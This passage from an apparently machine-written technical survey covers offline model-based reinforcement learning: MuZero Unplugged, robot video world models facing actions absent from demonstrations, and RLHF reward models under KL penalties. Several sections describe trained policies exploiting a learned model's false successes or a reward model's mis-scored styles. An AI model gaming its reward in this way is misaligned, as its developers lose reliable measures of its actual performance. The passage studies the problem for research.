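Running Reanalyse on stored data alone turns MuZero into an offline learner. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, call this version MuZero Unplugged. They trained it on 200 million frames from each of 46 Atari games, recorded while an earlier agent, DQN, was learning to play. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is DQN's score, MuZero Unplugged had a median score of 265.3%, compared with 54.0% for a network that only imitated the recorded actions. MuZero Unplugged did at least as well as DQN in 44 games, and in several its score was more than 20 times as high.

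MuZero Unplugged achieved this without any explicit penalty for unseen actions, and the dataset helps explain why. It spans DQN's training run, from nearly random play to its final skill, so it mixes the choices of many policies. DQN also explores by sometimes choosing an action at random. The dataset has about 50 million decisions per game, typically one every four frames, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. Even if only 1% of the decisions were random, each action would have been chosen at random about 28,000 times. These random choices don't depend on the state, whereas the choices of doctors who never withhold a drug from their sickest patients do. The data rarely include every action for one exact screen, but they do include every action across many similar screens.

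Schrittwieser and colleagues note that if the data never contain an action, the model cannot learn its reward, "limiting the maximum policy improvement step". They also trained on much smaller samples from five of the games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, MuZero Unplugged scored 15.6 with 10% of the data and −16.2 with 1%. Conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps its value estimates low, scored 19.3 with the same 1%. But MuZero Unplugged remained far ahead in Asterix, Breakout and Seaquest, so the more cautious method was not always better with less data.

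Simulated robots have continuous actions, so the search can consider only a sample of them. MuZero draws this sample from its own policy, which may rarely produce the actions in the dataset. Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore added the recorded action to the candidates at the start of every search and gave it a prior probability of 25%. MuZero then averaged 602 over nine tasks, compared with 487 for the best earlier method in their main comparison. But on a task with only 40 recorded episodes, swinging up a pole on a cart, MuZero scored 343, while the best earlier method scored 869. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to overfitting.

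### Is one step of planning enough?

A deep search allows errors to compound from one predicted step to the next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, replaced the tree search with a single step. Their method, ROSMO, estimates the *advantage* of each action:

advantage = predicted reward + γ × predicted value of the next state − predicted value of the current state

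It then multiplies each action's prior probability by e^advantage, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and trains the policy towards them. It also trains the policy to imitate recorded actions with a positive advantage, which keeps it closer to the behaviour policy.

Liu and colleagues compared ROSMO with their own version of MuZero Unplugged on three small tasks: catching a falling ball (Catch), balancing a pole, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They first varied the amount of data. ROSMO scored higher at every dataset size, and MuZero Unplugged did poorly with 1% of the data.

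The second test used data collected with noise. With a set probability, the environment carried out a random action instead of the agent's choice. In Catch, a perfect score is 1 and a random player averages −0.66.

| Probability of a random action in Catch | MuZero Unplugged | ROSMO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.984 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.772 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.916 |

At the highest noise level, MuZero Unplugged's results had a standard deviation of 0.422 over five runs, so some runs went much better than others. Compounding errors are one likely reason for the drop in performance. MuZero's dynamics model is also deterministic, so it predicts a single next state even when several are possible. ROSMO uses the same kind of model but looks only one step ahead with it.

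When trained on 10% of the data, MuZero Unplugged was also sensitive to the size of its dynamics network. It did best with 1,024 hidden units and much worse with fewer, while ROSMO's results hardly changed. The last test varied the number of simulations and the depth of the search. MuZero Unplugged failed to learn with very few simulations, and it did poorly with many simulations if the search could go deep. Limiting the depth removed much of the harm, which is good evidence that the deep predictions were causing it.

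On 12 Atari games, ROSMO scored 194% of the level of the agent that produced the data, and MuZero Unplugged scored 151%. These are averages over the middle half of the results. ROSMO reached 150% in 1 hour, while MuZero Unplugged took 17.8 hours on the same hardware.

This comparison doesn't prove that planning one step ahead is better than tree search in general. Liu and colleagues used a smaller network than the original MuZero Unplugged and only 20 simulations per search. ROSMO also has the imitation term, so the two methods differ in more than planning depth. Tree search did better in some games, including Amidar and Asterix.

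### What one-step lookahead gives up

A one-step search can miss a plan that needs two unusual actions in a row. Suppose the first action gives a reward of −0.1 and leads to a state where one action gives a reward of 1 and all others give 0. In the recorded data, players took the rewarding action in that state only 5% of the time. ROSMO learns its values from rewards along the recorded sequences, so it would value the state at about 0.05. With no discounting, the first action then scores −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05, which is worse than doing nothing. A two-step search would find the plan and earn 0.9. But if the predicted reward of 1 were an error, the same search would lose 0.1 on the first action and gain nothing from the second.

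One-step lookahead is enough when each choice looks good by itself. In the earlier example with two doctors, drug X stabilizes more patients than drug Y, and drug U then saves more stable patients than drug V. One-step lookahead would find the combination of X and U even though no patient received both.

Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference on the 46 Atari games by training networks in two ways and then choosing actions in three ways. The table shows median scores as percentages of DQN's.

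| Training target for the policy | Follow the policy | Take the best one-step value | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 54.0 | 159.2 | 169.7 |
| Search results (MuZero Unplugged) | 203.2 | 239.9 | 265.3 |

With a policy trained to imitate the records, one step of lookahead provides over 90% of the gain from tree search. With the full method, choosing actions by one-step value instead of tree search lowers the score from 265.3% to 239.9%, but the agent still benefits from the tree searches that supplied its training targets.

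### StarCraft, where most actions are missing

The strategy game StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions per step, because a player chooses a type of command, a group of units, a target and the time of the next action. No dataset could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on about 1.4 million games between human players ranked in the top 22%.

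The full MuZero Unplugged method failed here. When the researchers trained the policy on search results, it soon collapsed to a few actions with overestimated values. To investigate, they trained a new model to imitate the search's choices and ran the search again with that model. The second search made play worse. They think the search probably proposed actions outside the data and overestimated their values.

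A more limited use of search did help. The agent was trained only to imitate the human players and to estimate how often they won from each position. During play, it ran a tree search over only actions sampled from the imitation policy. The search chose just the type of command and its timing, and the imitation policy filled in the rest. Adding the search raised the agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 1425 to 1578. By the usual Elo formula, the agent with search should score about 71% against the one without it.

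The other successful agents similarly estimated the value of human play and then improved on it once. When Mathieu and colleagues updated the value estimates to follow the improving policy, performance rose and then deteriorated. A version of AlphaStar that also learned by playing new games reached an Elo of 2968. By the Elo formula, the best offline agent would win about one in 3,000 games against it. AlphaStar also had separate networks for the game's three factions and several orders of magnitude more computing power, so learning only from stored data does not explain the whole difference.

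### Later agents that plan from stored data

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes MuZero's search as computationally demanding to run for every decision and hard to extend to continuous actions. Later offline agents are designed to work around both limits, and they also guard more directly against errors in the model.

*Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) introduces BA-MCTS, which trains several dynamics and reward models on the same data. As an imagined sequence unfolds, the method gives more weight to the models that best explain it. It also lowers the reward wherever the models disagree. The tree search runs only during training. A policy network learns from its results and can then act without searching.

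BA-MCTS averaged 80.25 on twelve datasets from simulated walking and running robots, and removing its penalty for disagreement lowered that average. The next best method in the main comparison was MOBILE, which averaged 76.50 and had collapsed in the edge-of-reach experiment when given perfect dynamics. MuZero Unplugged had done well on other simulated robots, but an offline variant of MuZero did much worse than these methods and needed far more computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning the model and the policy in a single stage makes the problem harder.

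BA-MCTS was also tested on controlling the plasma in a simulated fusion reactor. Adding the tree search to an otherwise similar method reduced the average tracking error from 28.0 to 20.6. The simulator was a model learned from data, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform on a real reactor.

Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent, uses its world model without a tree search. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025). It first learns to imitate the players, then improves its policy by reinforcement learning on play simulated by its world model. During this stage, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The frozen copy plays a role similar to MuZero's policy prior.

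In 1,000 hour-long test games of Minecraft, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on a pretrained vision-language model. It found diamonds in 0.7%, or about 7 games, and was the first agent to do so without practice in the real game. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes on average to find a diamond. Hafner and colleagues found that training in imagination improved on imitation most at the hardest milestones and also helped the agent reach milestones faster.

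Other work uses more computation when the agent chooses an action. In *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) start with a policy trained to stay close to the recorded actions. Before each real action, their agent simulates several short futures from the current state, scores them with a reward model and a final value estimate, and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the score. They report consistent gains over strong offline methods on 18 datasets for simulated walking and running robots and 6 for maze navigation. Simulating the futures and calculating the adjustments take most of the computing time. A faster model that predicts each next state in a single pass keeps much of the gain with a fraction of the computation.

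## When do robot and video world models handle actions their demonstrations lack?

MuZero Unplugged learned from the records of an agent that sometimes acted at random, but robot world models usually learn from demonstrations, in which a person or a program carries out a task well. Many of these models are *video world models*, which take camera images and a sequence of motor commands and generate a video of what the robot will do.

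Demonstrations show few different actions in any one state. Experts rarely fail, and people who assemble imitation datasets often remove the failures that do occur. Experts also do nearly the same thing each time they face a given situation. In the earlier Push-T example, the demonstrations never show a move away from a distant block, just as the hospital's records never show vasopressors being withheld from the sickest patients.

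### Familiar parts in new combinations

Nam and colleagues built AnyGoal to test this kind of gap. They added eight new tasks to four simulated ones, keeping the same objects and physics but changing the goals. The models train only on the original four. A model trained on Push-T, for example, has to plan how an agent can reach a corner without touching the block.

Nam and colleagues check that each part of the state and action in a new task, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, is familiar on its own. At least 99% of each part's values in the new task must lie within the range of the training data, except for angles, which have no natural end points. At least 95% must be closer to the training average than the most distant 1% of training values are, and at least 95% must lie where the training data are denser than around the most isolated 1% of training values. All eight tasks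 pass.

A further check measures the share of a task's combinations of action, agent and objects that fall where training data are reasonably dense. A low share means that many of the combinations are unseen or rare, but the check can't distinguish between the two. The share is also only a rough guide, because a combination in one of the tasks has 33 values, and density estimates are unreliable in so many dimensions.

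The cube task is another example of low action sensitivity, meaning that the model's prediction changes little when a different action replaces the recorded one. Experts mostly move vertically while the gripper is low, and the model's predictions depended less on the action in those positions.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, found an example of weak control in DreamDojo, a publicly released robot world model. When they set the command to zero, the robot in the generated video kept moving. They attribute this to DreamDojo's pretraining, which used videos without recorded commands. A second model inferred an action from each pair of frames, but these actions also reflected the background and small camera shifts.

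### Free movement and contact

A model that works from images can fail by misreading the image or by mispredicting the movement. To separate these causes, Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors that receive the true positions and angles. The planner compared 300 action sequences at a time and refined them over 30 rounds. Every goal was reachable because it was a state that a recorded run had reached 25 steps later.

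The table compares the three predictors. Its last column gives the prediction error on the new task divided by the error on the training task, for predictions five simulator steps ahead.

| Training task | New task | Success on training task | Success on new task | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk between two rooms | Follow a triangular route | 99–100% | 100% | 0.01–1.03 |
| Push-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | 89–93% | 99–100% | 1.2–1.3 |
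| Insert a peg | Move round the box without touching the peg | 71–74% | 81–92% | 0.08–1.45 |
| Move a cube | Move the gripper and leave the cube alone | 21–30% | 58–95% | 0.06–30 |
| Push-T | Turn the block the opposite way on the target | 89–93% | 54–71% | 70–476 |
| Push-T | Push the block away from the target | 89–93% | 76–81% | 13–52 |
| Insert a peg | Pull the peg out and put it elsewhere | 71–74% | 17–25% | 4–54 |
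| Move a cube | Grip the cube by opposite edges | 21–30% | 11–19% | 0.6–1,026 |

Planning did at least as well on the four tasks with free movement as on the training task, but it did worse on the four with contact for every predictor.

Part of the difference comes from how hard the tasks are. Moving a gripper through the air is easier than carrying a cube, which is probably why success could rise from 30% to 95% on a task missing from the training data. Pulling out a peg may also be harder than inserting it. Training a model on the new tasks would show how much of the loss comes from the missing combinations, but Nam and colleagues use those tasks only for testing.

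Prediction error, which is harder to explain away, rose between 4-fold and 1,000-fold with contact, except for one predictor, whose error fell when the robot gripped the cube by its edges. That predictor had not generalized better than the other two. All three had similar errors on the new task, between 0.03 and 0.05, but its error on the training task was about a thousand times larger than theirs.

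Even when the gripper moved freely and left the cube alone, two predictors' errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold, although planning improved. Those errors were still more than 30 times smaller than with the unfamiliar grip. Nam and colleagues point out that a planner can succeed in free space with imprecise predictions because many paths lead to the goal, while few action sequences work when it has to move an object.

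Image-based models could fail even in free movement. On the task of avoiding the Push-T block, one model's success fell from 85% to 27%, another's from 74% to 11%, and a third's from 43% to zero. Familiar positions can combine into an unfamiliar image, so these models may have to extrapolate before they predict any movement. A fourth image-based model stayed at 85%. It is also trained to infer the command from two successive states, which encourages it to represent what commands change. But its success still fell to 32% when it had to turn the block the opposite way.

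### When recombination can work

Nam and colleagues explain the split with the favourable case described earlier, in which each part of the next state depends on only a small set of state and action variables, u. They apply it separately to each *regime*, such as free motion, contact or grasping. A model can then correctly predict the next state for a new combination of state and action if it has learned the right function of u for each part and each u lies within the training data for that regime. The full combination need not lie within that data.

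A model can sometimes predict the effects of unseen actions even when they involve contact. If a block's movement depends only on where a finger touches it and how hard the finger pushes, pushes in one corner of the table help a model predict pushes in every other corner. Gripping a cube by its edges is different because the points of contact are new, so the data doesn't cover them and the model can't predict the result by recombining familiar effects.

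The other condition may fail even when u is well covered, because a model can fit demonstrations without fully using the command. Nam and colleagues present their account as a sufficient condition and don't claim that expert data will reveal the right functions.

Overall coverage is therefore a poor predictor of failure. All eight new tasks contain many thinly covered combinations, but with true states only the four with contact consistently failed. These results suggest measuring coverage separately for each effect a plan relies on. Nam and colleagues name Hansen and Wang's *Hallucination in World Models Is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), which studies failures related to coverage, as the work closest to theirs.

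### Commands that no expert gave

Success at planning is an indirect test of a model, because a planner can succeed with wrong predictions. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the predictions directly by giving six video world models 1,750 command sequences from 50 tasks and running the same commands in a simulator for comparison.

Some command sequences came from the expert demonstrations. The others were expert commands replayed from a different starting state, expert commands with small changes, commands chosen by a learned policy, and commands sampled from the robot's full feasible range. A program estimated the position and rotation of the grippers in each generated video and compared their path with the true one. On videos from the simulator, its position estimates were off by only about 3 millimetres. Videos in which the picture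 or the robot's arm became badly distorted received a fixed error of 0.3 metres.

For models trained on expert demonstrations, the average error was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher on the other commands than on the experts' own. Some of that increase comes from the fixed penalty of 0.3 metres for each broken video. Broken videos were 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points more common on the other commands, which adds roughly 0.01 to 0.02 metres to the average. The error in the path alone, which also counts rotation, rose by 0.010 to 0.035. A gripper that is 2 or 3 centimetres off can easily miss the handle of a cup.

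Chen and colleagues then trained the same six models on a mixture that included all the other kinds of command, with the same number of training updates. The path error, averaged over all the test commands, fell by between 21% and 47%. In a separate experiment they widened the data one kind at a time:

| Training data | Path error |
|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.0314 |
| + samples of feasible commands | 0.0282 |
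| + small changes to expert commands | 0.0270 |
| + expert commands from other starting states | 0.0242 |
| + commands from a learned policy | 0.0204 |

The policy's commands brought the largest drop even though they were added last, but the order may still have affected the size of each drop. The test commands were of the same kinds as the added training data, so the experiment shows that a model improves on the kinds of action it trains on, but not how it would do on other kinds.

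Chen and colleagues then used pairs of records with the same starting image but different commands. They trained the model so that the difference between its two predictions matched the difference between the two real outcomes. This directly penalizes predictions that don't change with the command. The path error fell from 0.0204 to 0.0176, and to 0.0138 when they also trained the model's internal features to reveal how the grippers would move.

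### Predicted success for actions that fail

A planner is especially vulnerable to errors in which the model predicts success for actions that fail. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a policy's commands fail to pick up a cup, but the generated video shows the robot lifting the cup and pouring out its contents.

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors are. They changed successful actions so that the actions should fail, for example by weakening the grip, letting go too early or tilting the wrist. A model's score is the percentage of these cases in which its video shows the failure. Only three of the 12 models and versions they tested scored above 50%.

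A model could do well on normal tasks and still score poorly on failures. The video generator Kling 3.0 Omni completed every normal task but showed the failure in only 36% of the altered ones. Further training on successful demonstrations from a humanoid robot raised the smaller DreamDojo model's completion of normal tasks from 14% to 92%, while its score on failures fell from 48.7% to 23.1%.

That fall could be less worrying than it looks, because a model that completes only 14% of normal tasks rarely shows success, so it will also show many failures when an action should fail. But the larger DreamDojo model completed only 18% of normal tasks before the extra training and scored just 12.8% on failures, so doing badly on normal tasks doesn't reliably produce a high score on failures. The larger model's low score also suggests that making a model larger isn't enough to fix the problem.

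The scores are fairly rough, because nearly all are whole multiples of 1/39 and so each probably rests on about 39 videos. Vision-language models judged the outcomes, with over 85% agreement with human experts. Yang and colleagues used basic physics to decide that an altered action should fail, whereas Chen and colleagues ran every command in a simulator. Half of the models, including the best scorer, Wan 2.1, at 87.2%, received the failing action as a written description instead of motor commands. A description that mentions dropping an object makes the failure much easier to depict.

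A policy that trains inside a world model can get much worse if the model shows success for commands that would actually fail, because the policy learns to repeat those commands. Chen and colleagues tested an existing method that trains a robot policy partly on imagined attempts, using a world model initially trained on expert data. On a task that involved rotating a QR code, the policy succeeded in 59% of 100 runs in the actual simulator at the start, 46% after one round of training and 14% after two. They found that some imagined attempts appeared to make progress because the arms were distorted or the grippers vanished, while others looked plausible but didn't match the commands.

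### Low prediction error with poor planning

A low average prediction error doesn't rule out these problems. Suppose three actions would move a robot to positions 1, 2 and 3. One model predicts 6, 7 and 8, which gives a mean squared error of 25. Another predicts 2 for every action, which gives an error of only 0.67. If the robot should go as far as possible, choosing the action with the highest prediction works with the first model, but the second gives no reason to prefer any action.

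Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error of real models accordingly:

mean squared error = (error in the average over actions)² + average of (error in each action's difference from that average)²

In the example, the model that predicts 6, 7 and 8 has a first term of 25 and a second term of 0, while the model that always predicts 2 has a first term of 0 and a second term of 0.67. An error that all actions share can still lead to the wrong choice of action. If the robot should stop at position 3 and relies on the model that predicts 6, 7 and 8, it will choose the action with the prediction of 6, the closest to 3, but that action leads to position 1.

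Min and colleagues examined four kinds of world model on four simulated tasks. For each task, they ran 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting states, so they knew the true result of every sequence. The shared error was clearly the larger part of the error in 14 of the 16 model-task pairs.

They then used the true results to correct one part of the error at a time. In six of those 14 pairs, correcting the differences between actions left more total error than correcting the shared error, but gave a better ranking of the options and a better top 30. Correcting the shared error didn't clearly give better choices in any of the 16 pairs. It did work better on two tasks in a separate test with another model, in which the robot carried out the average of the 30 best sequences. The total error therefore doesn't show which part a developer should fix.

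All of the models in these tests used their action input, since hiding or shuffling the actions made their predictions worse. But in the two-room task, two models used it wrongly. The differences they predicted between actions were about the right size but pointed largely in the wrong direction. Their agreement with the true directions was 0.43 and 0.29, where 1 is perfect. A test of action sensitivity alone would miss this fault because it measures only how much the prediction changes.

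In an extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the part of a model's training that keeps its internal representations of different images distinct. Prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but planning success also fell on every task. When the representations of all images are nearly the same, the next one is easy to predict but useless for choosing an action.

It isn't yet clear that training a model to predict these differences better also improves its plans. Min and colleagues compared six training objectives in 72 runs. On one task, an objective reduced the relevant error by 8%, but planning success changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to +3.5). On the cube task, even planning with the true outcomes didn't help, because distance in the model's internal representation had almost no relation to the cube's distance from its goal.

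### Training on near misses

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, deliberately collected the failures that demonstrations lack. They trained a video world model on 35,000 recordings from 23 simulated tasks, including many near misses in which a small positioning error made the attempt fail. For each new task, they added about 50 successes and 50 failures. The model also predicts whether an attempt succeeds, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

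On eight tasks with 50 test sequences each, the outcome in the generated video matched the real one in 78% to 94% of cases, averaging 88.5%. The predicted reward was right in 87% of cases on average. These averages combine false successes with false failures, and a policy trained for high predicted reward will tend to exploit the false successes.

Training in the model nevertheless improved the policies. Success rates rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points on simulated tasks, and by 23.4 and 13.3 points on two tasks with a real robot. After another round, the gains on the real robot were 36.7 and 26.6 points. Between the rounds, Liu and colleagues ran the improved policy on the robot and added its successes and failures to the data, so the later gains did not come from a fixed dataset.

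Chen and colleagues also trained policies inside their own model, using filters to remove imagined attempts that made little progress or whose movements didn't match the commands. On all four real-robot tasks, the final success rates were 12 to 24 points higher than with a model trained on expert demonstrations. Each rate comes from 25 trials, so the gain is three to six more successes per task. The two world models also differed in design and training objectives, so wider action data may explain only part of the gain.

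In these successful cases, the training data showed how different commands lead to different results in similar situations, including the policy's own typical failures. The free-movement tasks in AnyGoal needed less of this variety, because the effect of a command there depends almost entirely on the robot's own position. The worst failures occurred where the result depended on a kind of contact or a mistake that the demonstrations rarely or never showed.

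A penalty kept Dreamer 4's play close to that of the recorded Minecraft players, so accurate predictions about actions those players avoided mattered less.

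## Do reward models for language models fail on unseen responses?

For a language model, the action is the whole response to a prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so nearly every response a model writes is missing from the stored dataset. A reward model is useful here only if it generalizes to unseen responses. How well it generalizes depends on which responses people compared and how far training then moves the language model away from them.

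### What comparisons leave open

Most people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give one response a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the dataset therefore usually consists of prompts, pairs of responses and the choices that people made. The *Bradley-Terry model* connects these choices to rewards. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

P(people prefer response 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

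Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood.

Suppose people prefer answers with worked examples to plain answers in 73% of comparisons. Under the formula, the answers with worked examples then score about 1 point higher. The two scores could be 1 and 0, or 6 and 5. If nobody compared either kind with answers that cite sources, the answers that cite sources could score −10 or +10 without changing the probability of the recorded choices.

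A chain of comparisons linking two responses is enough to determine the difference between their scores, even if people never compared the two directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe the comparisons as a graph with a line between any two responses that people compared. If the graph is connected, the data determine all the scores up to a shared constant. If it has two separate parts, the data don't determine how scores in one part compare with scores in the other.

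With so many possible responses, a reward model has to work with shared features such as length or tone. Latham and Moharrami (2026) explain in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify a weight only if the compared responses differ in a way that reveals it. If both responses in every pair have the same tone, the data can't be used to learn the weight on tone. They also point out that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the choices. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether the best response to a prompt is good enough.

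### How far training can move the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. A response must be among the n to be kept, so its chance of being kept is at most n times its probability in a single draw. For example, best-of-16 makes a response at most 16 times as likely.

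Training the language model on the scores can move it much further. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio between the new policy π and the starting model π₀, also called the reference policy. For one prompt, training then maximizes the average over the new policy's responses y of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

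where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = sum over all y of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

This is because the objective, written in terms of π*, equals β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only if π is π*.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, e^(r(y)/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β). Z is an average of such numbers, so it is at least 1, and the density ratio π*(y)/π₀(y) is at most e^(1/β). This bound is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on it.

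The bound holds for a learned reward as well as for the true one, so it limits how much a wrong score can raise a response's probability. A response that the starting model writes once in a million times can reach a probability of about 2% at β = 0.1, but only 2.7 in a million at β = 1. The range of the scores matters as much as β. If a reward model's scores span 5 points instead of 1, the bound becomes e^(5/β).

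A response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies that probability by a finite number. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, note that such responses therefore don't reduce the data's coverage of the best policy. Missing them doesn't count as a loss either, however good they are. Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, but one that starts at 10⁻¹² can rise to at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.1.

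The bound applies to a single response with one reward. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that it can fail for an agent that acts over many steps with random outcomes, such as replies from users. After each unlucky outcome, the policy chooses again and can again make one action more likely than it is under the starting model. These increases multiply, so the ratio for a whole path can grow without limit. Liu proves a weaker bound for this case. If β is six times the effective horizon, any event with a probability of 1% under the best policy has a probability of at least 0.006% under the starting model. With deterministic transitions and a fixed number of steps, the ratio would be at most e^(1/6), or about 1.2.

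### How wrong the scores become after training

The same bound limits how much the reward model's error can grow. If no response becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely, the average squared error on the new policy's responses is at most e^(1/β) times the average on the starting model's responses. At β = 1, an error of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.027. At β = 0.1, the bound is 220, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 1.

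*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the difference between the reward model's quality on the training responses and on the optimized policy's responses the *reward-model generalization gap*. Accuracy, the usual test, does not measure this gap. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting half. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses have a confident style that the reward model scores at 1, and it scores everything else at 0.5. If people dislike the style, the mistake affects about 2% of pairs and lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Training would raise the share of confident responses from 1% to 1.6% at β = 1 and to 60% at β = 0.1.

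Few studies have directly measured how reward models do on the responses of a model they were not built for. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) did this for a reward meant to give the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers calibrated the reward on answers from four models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku), froze it and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. They checked all 25,600 answers that Qwen wrote during a training run against an answer key. Throughout the 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy. Qwen's answers grew longer, but this did not increase the reward.

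So a frozen reward model can still work on another model's responses as they change. But this test was fairly favourable, because the answers were objectively right or wrong and the run was short. An average can also hide individual answers with scores that are much too high.

Results across preference datasets are less encouraging. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on datasets they weren't trained on and found that the models did worse. The datasets differed in their prompts, the length and source of their responses, and the instructions given to labellers, so we can't attribute the drop to unfamiliar responses alone. A reward model may also look wrong because the new labellers wanted something else.

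*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) isolates the effect of changes in the policy during training. It shows that a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses is an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy, so more data of the same kind may not correct it. Refitting the reward model during training, with more weight on the responses that the current policy favours, significantly improved results on summarization and chatbot tasks. This suggests that the original fit was worse for the updated policy than for the starting model.

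### Does a reward model need pessimism?

Theorists disagree about whether the KL penalty is protection enough, or whether the scores also need pessimism, which lowers them where data are thin.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which treating the fitted scores as accurate fails. It has four responses and two features that matter, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward | Comparisons |
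|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | −0.9 | many, all with response 2 |
| 2 | yes | no | −1 | many with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | one, with response 2 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0.1 | none |

Response 2 is worse than response 3, but under the Bradley-Terry model it has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a large positive weight, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring response chooses response 1 or 2. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.1, no matter how many times people compare responses 1 and 2.

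A pessimistic learner discounts the first feature's weight because it is estimated from a single comparison. The second feature's weight is well measured, since responses 1 and 2 differ only in that feature. With enough data, the learner can therefore safely choose response 4, the best one, even though nobody ever compared it with anything. The mistake in this example comes from a response that was in the data many times.

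Wu and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, use its scores without correction, and prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one. "Greedy" in their title refers to this use of the scores, but the policy still chooses at random, with the probabilities the KL formula gives.

The two results are consistent because they assume different things. Zhu and colleagues compare the policy with the single best response. Wu and colleagues compare it with the best policy under the KL penalty, which can never be far from the starting model. They also require the comparisons to cover every pair of responses that the starting model might produce. In the example with four responses, this requirement fails if the starting model might produce response 4. If the starting model never produces it, the best policy under the KL penalty doesn't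 either, so missing response 4 doesn't make a policy worse by Wu and colleagues' measure.

Their guarantee also depends heavily on β. To come within ε of the best policy, they require at least

(6/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × C × log(N/δ) / ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the data cover the starting model's pairs, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The part that depends on β is about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. Their simulations used β = 1 and let the learner collect new data, so they don't show what happens with a weak penalty and a fixed dataset.

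Ji and colleagues show that pessimism can avoid this explicit exponential factor in a simpler setting, where the learner sees rewards directly. For one prompt with A possible responses and n records, the shortfall is roughly AC/(βn) under a strong penalty and √(AC/n) under a weak one. C, the highest density ratio of the best policy, can be as large as e^(1/β), but only if the best responses are that rare in the data. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

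In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual KL penalty, which Zhu and colleagues had seen as a practical substitute for pessimism, is too weak if the goal is a high true reward. They say that methods relying on it generally need data covering every candidate policy, while pessimistic methods do not. Their objection is that the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio, so if a response becomes 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is just 6.9. They propose a penalty that grows with the ratio itself.

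Liu's November 2026 paper gives the clearest account of when the uncorrected scores fail. A simplified version of its construction has one prompt and directly recorded results. One response makes up half of the starting model's output and succeeds 75% of the time. The other half is spread evenly over 10,000 rare responses, each of which succeeds 50% of the time, so the starting model succeeds 62.5% of the time overall.

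In 10,000 records, about 1,700 of the rare responses will have appeared and succeeded every time, most of them having been tried only once. The table shows the result when training assumes that these responses always succeed and gives unseen responses a score of 0.

| β | Share of output from rare responses with a perfect record | Actual success rate | Success rate of the best policy under the KL penalty |
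|---|---|---|---|
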